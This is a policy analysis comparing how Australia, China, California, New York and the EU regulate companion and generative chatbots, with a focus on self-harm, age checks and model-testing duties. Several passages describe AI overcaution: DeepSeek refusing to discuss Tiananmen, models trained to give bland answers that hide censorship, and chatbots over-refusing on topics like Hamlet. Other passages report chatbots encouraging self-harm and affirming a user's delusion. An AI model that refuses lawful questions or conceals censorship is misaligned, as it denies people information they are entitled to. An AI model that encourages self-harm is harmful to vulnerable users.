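Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, criticises the Commission for leaving therapy chatbots to further monitoring even though, he writes, they have caused documented deaths in Europe. He says they fall "entirely outside" the high-risk rules, which is slightly too strong given the exception for emotion recognition. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a Sciences Po law clinic, reports on tests of Replika, Character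 AI and Snapchat's My AI and also finds gaps in EU law.

The Commission argues for waiting because authorities have little experience with the Act so far. Another reason to wait is that most mid-sized chatbots are harmless, and the full high-risk duties would be excessive for a shop's help bot. But the Commission wants to collect evidence "especially once" the high-risk rules apply, and the 2026 amendments have delayed those rules until December 2027. Even then, the rules will not cover most companion apps, so enforcing them may reveal little about such apps.

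The Commission could not easily close the gap by itself either. It can add a use to the high-risk list only within eight existing areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and companionship does not seem to belong to any of them. A new ban would also need legislation. In the meantime, injured people may be able to sue under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Like British product law, the directive helps only after an injury.

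The new ban on image generators is a possible model for such legislation. A similar rule could forbid companies from offering a chatbot if encouragement of suicide or self-harm is a foreseeable, reproducible outcome and the safeguards are inadequate. It would be harder to draft, because whether a sentence encourages self-harm depends on the conversation around it, while a realistic nude is usually easy to recognise. But it would apply to an app with two million users, and it would not require the provider to prevent every bad reply.

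## Which countries already place safety duties on the model or the chatbot?

A companion app with two million users can fall outside both of the EU's main laws, but Australia, China, California and New York all have rules for such apps. Australia added its rules to an existing online safety law. China made the provider of a generative service responsible for what the service produces. California and New York each passed a short law on companion chatbots.

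### Australia's standard on unlawful material

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner ("eSafety"), can set binding standards under the Online Safety Act 2021. One of them, eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material)* (2024), took effect in December 2024. It covers "designated internet services", a broad category that includes most websites and apps other than social media and messaging, and deals with the most serious material, such as child sexual exploitation, support for terrorism and extreme violence.

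Australia classes a service as "high impact generative AI" if people can use it to produce material with a machine learning model, and if it could generate material that the country's classification scheme would ban or restrict as sexually explicit. The definition covers private chats, and it applies whether or not the chatbot searches the web and regardless of who "generated" the words. It therefore avoids the questions that cause so much trouble under the UK's Online Safety Act (OSA).

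Section 22(3) requires the provider of such a service to:

- prevent the service from generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material
- regularly test its models for the risk that people will use them to make such material
- promptly adjust the models after testing
- automatically detect child abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs, and act on it
- make the model's output distinguishable as AI-generated.

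Before making a material change to the service, the provider must also assess which safety features to add. If it has at least a million monthly users in Australia, it must invest in better safeguards every year.

These duties apply to a model rather than to posts. However, the standard sets no acceptable failure rate and doesn't explain how to test for child abuse material without creating any.

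A service falls outside the category if its controls make the risk of generating the most restricted material "immaterial". This rewards good safeguards, and the provider normally still has to carry out the standard's general risk assessment. But "immaterial" has no numerical definition, and the provider is the first to judge whether its own product qualifies.

The standard places few duties on a developer that supplies its trained model for other businesses to build into their own products. It classes this as an "enterprise" service, which is in the lowest risk tier. The developer must keep records, give eSafety documents on request and notify it of features that significantly increase the risk, but does not have to test the model. That duty falls on the app company, even though some providers lack "sufficient visibility and control of their models", according to a note to section 22.

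Sites that let users upload models, such as Civitai and Hugging Face, are "model distribution platforms". Their terms must require account holders to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk that any model they upload will be used to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If a site learns that someone has used a model this way, it must take appropriate action, such as restricting access to the model. People can report a model for what it generates, even if the picture was made outside the site. When eSafety asks for a compliance report, the site must state how many models it found in breach of its terms on such material.

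This spares the site from testing every upload. Exempting a site that also lets visitors run the models on its own computers is harder to justify, because that site could filter the output. Section 22(3) does not apply to such a site because it is not a high impact generative AI service.

### Codes for chatbots that children use

The 2024 standard would not help the fifteen-year-old who asks how to hide skipped meals, because such advice is lawful. Australia dealt with lawful but harmful material in a second set of rules, the Age-Restricted Material Codes. AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids* gives their start date as 9 March 2026. According to eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026), industry drafted the codes, and eSafety registered them after deciding they gave the community appropriate protection.

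eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) covers most standalone chatbots. (eSafety's published copy still has a draft header from February 2025.) It applies to generative services that could produce pornography, other highly sexually explicit material, self-harm material, high impact violence or instructions for violence. For each kind of material, the provider assesses how likely Australian children are to generate it.

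| Risk | Main duty |
|---|---|
| High (Tier 1) | Check users' ages and control access |
| Moderate (Tier 2) | Either check ages, or prevent the material, regularly test the model and adjust it |
| Low (Tier 3) | None of the code's measures on generated material |

In the moderate tier, the duty that would help the girl most applies to companies that choose not to check ages. They would have to test for harmful answers and retrain the model or add other safeguards. Tips on hiding skipped meals would probably count, because eSafety (2026) says the codes cover disordered eating as well as suicide and self-harm.

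The highest-risk services have no equivalent duty to test the model. A companion app in Tier 1 can comply with the main measure by keeping children out, while its model keeps giving adults the same answers. The app must also consider extra safeguards before a change that would significantly increase the risk to children, and provide a page with details of counselling services. But the code does not require the chatbot to mention those services when somebody says they want to die.

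A separate code covers chatbots inside social networks. Under eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026), a network must assess how likely children are to use its companion chatbot to generate each kind of material. The network can't exclude the chatbot from this assessment by arguing that a chatbot is not a user, as X might try to do with Grok in the UK.

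The codes require much less of model distribution platforms. These platforms must enforce their terms, give people a way to report breaches and tell customers to obey Australian content law. According to the guidance, a site's existing terms may already be enough.

### What has eSafety done so far?

In October 2025, before the codes took effect, eSafety sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, asking how they protected children. eSafety said a company that did not answer risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. One of the four, Character.AI, reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia.

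eSafety later published the answers:

| Company | Some of the failings | What it did after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | No robust age check | Introduced age checks in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chai | No crisis referral when it detected self-harm; did not check outputs across all its models | Made users pay to chat |
| Nomi | No crisis referral; no dedicated safety staff; did not red-team all its models | Promised further age checks |
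| Chub AI | No crisis referral; no dedicated safety staff; did not red-team all its models | Blocked Australian users |

These are substantial changes for a power that only requires companies to answer questions. But the companies knew the codes were coming, and Character.AI faced lawsuits in the United States, so it's hard to say how much the notices contributed. Most of the changes concern who can use the service, and none of them shows that a model now gives fewer harmful answers. The report is also based on what the companies told eSafety, not on tests of their chatbots.

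The number of children involved is uncertain too. In an eSafety survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 8% said they had used an AI companion, from which eSafety estimates a national total of around 200,000. Many more had used a general assistant, and eSafety notes that the two products are becoming harder to tell apart.

eSafety first enforced the codes against a nudification service run from Argentina that had nearly 40,000 visits a month from Australia. The company had not replied to eSafety's earlier approaches. About two months after the codes began, eSafety ordered it to introduce stronger protections for children within 14 days. A company that disobeys such a direction can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, and eSafety can have search engines remove links to its site.

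Three other nudification services withdrew from Australia in late 2025 after action by eSafety. Pupils had used them to make child sexual exploitation material in schools. The services have since returned under a new owner, with compulsory age checks. Like the duty Ofcom enforced against Undress.cc, these checks do not restrict what adults can make.

Neither the standard nor the codes have led to any published figures on how often models fail. eSafety could not ask for compliance reports under the standard until December 2025, and the first reports under the code for standalone chatbots can't be due before March 2027.

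### Australia's new duty of care

On 25 November 2026 the Australian Parliament passed a broader law, the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act. According to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026), it requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and it covers AI services as well as social media and games. The site also reports that the maximum fine is 5% of global annual revenue and that people harmed by a breach will be able to seek a legal remedy.

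Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the lower house amended the definition of harm to children to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed the amendment with the government's support. It does not ban children from using chatbots.

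A company could test for such behaviour by checking whether its character discourages a child from seeing friends. Separating dependence from ordinary friendliness will be difficult, since a chatbot that remembers a child's name and asks about her day might do good or harm.

The Act also gives eSafety powers over nudification services, regardless of the user's age. By early December, eSafety could issue removal and blocking notices against apps and websites designed or mainly used to make fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

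Lawful speech was a concern during the bill's passage. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) has a section on "excluded material" that covers public health, harm reduction, public-interest and religious material. Such exclusions matter for chatbots because warning a drug user about a dangerous dose requires much the same facts as encouraging the drug's use.

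### China's rules on generative services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have applied since 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal use. Six articles are especially relevant:

- Article 4 lists what services must not generate, including content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines social stability. It also covers terrorism, obscenity and "false and harmful information", and forbids harm to people's physical or mental health.
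- Article 7 requires lawful sources for training data and effective steps to improve the data's accuracy, objectivity and diversity.
- Article 9 gives the provider the legal responsibility of a producer of online content.
- Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report it to the authorities.
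- Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration of the algorithm for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.
- Article 22 counts companies that offer a model through an API as providers.

Article 9 of China's generative AI rules treats a chatbot company as the producer of the content its model generates, which avoids the European argument about whether the company is a host or an author. Article 14 suits a model better than an ordinary removal duty does because it also requires the company to correct the model, for example by retraining it. A 2023 draft gave companies three months to retrain, but the final version sets no deadline. Article 22 also applies these duties to developers that offer their models through an API, which Australia's standard mostly does not do.

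China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for these duties in a technical standard published in February 2024 (TC260-003). Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

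Neither the OSA nor the EU's Digital Services Act has such a limit on wrongful refusals. But the 90% threshold is lenient, since a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass.

### The cost to lawful speech in China

The mechanism that makes a company correct dangerous medical advice also makes it suppress political criticism. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, refuses to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A question about those events would be lawful in Britain or Germany, and a good answer would help a history student.

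The vague wording of Article 4 gives companies good reason to refuse questions near the boundary. A company can't know in advance which remarks an official will think damage the country's image, and it is responsible if it guesses wrong. The 5% limit on refusals helps only with topics that the testers include among questions a model should answer. Training can also lead a model to give bland answers that hide the censorship.

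A democracy could copy the procedure without the list of banned opinions. It could require a company to correct a model that repeatedly gives overdose instructions, publish the test and let courts review it. But the Chinese example is a reason to limit such a duty to specific harms, since a government could use the same procedure to remove almost any content it wanted.

### China's newer rules on human-like chatbots

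On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published separate measures on services that imitate a human personality (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The measures took effect on 15 July, and their aims include protecting national security and individuals' rights (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). According to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, they limit how models behave and hold providers liable for breaches. Article 9 gives providers organisational duties (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*, 2026).

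The December 2025 draft would have required companies to have a human take over a conversation if a user said they were going to kill themselves, and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the draft did not apply to products for users overseas, so a Chinese company could have offered foreign children a companion without these safeguards.

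A human takeover could save a life when a referral message would not, but it would also mean that employees read some of the most private conversations people have. The draft also combined protection with censorship, as the 2023 measures do. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) lists threats to national security and illegal religious activity among the content the draft prohibited, along with obscenity, gambling and violence.

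### California's law on companion chatbots

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "companion chatbots", AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that the law excludes chatbots used solely for purposes such as customer service. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how a company markets it, the law may also cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

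An operator has these main duties:

1. It must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could otherwise think it was human.
2. It must have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. It cannot let the chatbot talk to users without one.
3. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI and give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

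From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The reports will include the number of crisis referrals, which will be hard to interpret because it could rise either when a company gets better at recognising distress or when more of its users are distressed.

The law does not require an operator to test its model or meet a failure rate, so a company with a poor protocol might argue it has complied. Most of the extra protections for children apply only if the company knows a user's age, so the company has little reason to find out. The law may also fail to protect the girl who skips meals, because it mentions self-harm but not eating disorders.

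AB 1064, a bill that California's governor vetoed on the same day, would have helped her more. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or several other harms. The governor thought it could amount to a complete ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, since almost any model can give one bad answer. The EU's new ban on image generators that lack safeguards avoids this problem because it applies only when the harmful output is reproducible as well as foreseeable.

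SB 243 is unusual in letting a person injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If an operator failed to send one required reminder to each of 10,000 known minors, and all of them could prove an injury, it could owe $10 million. That gives companies a strong incentive to send the reminders, although nobody has shown that reminders prevent self-harm.

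A California bill to amend the section containing these duties won a committee vote by 12 to 1 in July 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB300*, 2026).

### New York's law

New York's law, passed as part of a budget bill, took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. Operators must also tell every user, adult or child, that the companion is not human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

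The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's law was the first of its kind with protections specifically for minors, and highlights that it lets injured people sue. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law instead, so injured people cannot sue under it, but the state can act before anyone has proved an injury.

New York's definition of an AI companion is narrower. It covers only systems that remember earlier conversations to personalise the relationship, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A company might avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions, even if its chatbot still handled suicidal users badly.

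Neither law would do much to help the man whose chatbot agreed that his neighbours were sending him signals. In New York, the chatbot would have to tell him every three hours that it is a machine, but he might already know that and still believe it is right.

### Federal bills and the First Amendment

Legislators in US states have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose warns of a patchwork of rules and criticises legislators for copying age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media laws. This criticism fits AB 1064 better than SB 243, which relies mostly on disclosure and crisis referrals.

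Congress has considered replacing or limiting state AI laws. One budget bill would have banned enforcing them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But the order said that the national law he planned to propose should not override states' child safety protections, so much of SB 243 could stay in place.

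Congress has also worked on chatbot rules. The US Senate's *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures* (2026), known as the GUARD Act, came out of committee in May. In August a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The proposals conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless".

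Rules about what a chatbot may write are particularly open to First Amendment challenges. American courts accept requirements to disclose plain facts, such as "this is an AI", more readily than restrictions based on content. SB 243's duty to prevent content about suicide is therefore easier to challenge than its disclosure rules, especially if a company applies it so broadly that the chatbot won't discuss *Hamlet* or help a bereaved parent. California could reply that it is regulating product design, but the courts would first have to decide how far a chatbot's output counts as speech.

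### How the rules compare

If the fifteen-year-old lived in Sydney, the codes would probably require her chatbot's provider to check her age or to test and correct the model, unless it had rated the risk as low. In Shanghai, the provider would be responsible for the chatbot's answer under a general ban on harming people's health, and would also have to block answers about Tiananmen. In Los Angeles, the provider would have to remind her to take a break if it knew her age, and refer her to a crisis service if she mentioned suicide.

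Australia's moderate-risk tier is the most useful of these rules for a country that wants to protect users without controlling political speech. It would be better if the duty to test also covered high-risk services and, as in China, developers that rent out their models. California's right to sue could be added to either system. None of these governments has yet published measurements of harmful answers before and after its rules took effect, so the case for the rules still rests on their design rather than on proven results.

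| Rules | Who is regulated? | What triggers the duty? | Training, testing, output or release? | Who enforces it? | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2024 standard | Providers of generative services; model distribution platforms | Ability to generate sexually explicit or banned material; hosting uploaded models | All four for generative services, through checks before material changes; mainly terms and access for platforms | eSafety | No published failure rates |
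| Australia, 2026 codes | Generative services, including companion chatbots | Risk that children will generate restricted material | Age checks for high risk; age checks or testing and output controls for moderate risk | eSafety | Age checks and withdrawals, though other pressures may have contributed |
| Australia, 2026 duty of care | Online services, including AI services | Foreseeable harm | Design and output | eSafety; injured people | Too new |
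| China, 2023 measures | Providers of public generative services, including through APIs | Offering the service to the public in mainland China | All four | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Visible refusals on political topics; no comparable figures on safety |
| China, 2026 measures | Providers of human-like chatbots | Simulating a human personality | Mainly behaviour and output | Five agencies | Too new |
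| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Ability to meet social needs; extra duties for known minors | Output and disclosure | Injured people, through lawsuits | First annual reports due from July 2027 |
| New York | Operators of AI companions | Simulating a sustained relationship | Crisis response and disclosure | Attorney general | No published measurement of harm |
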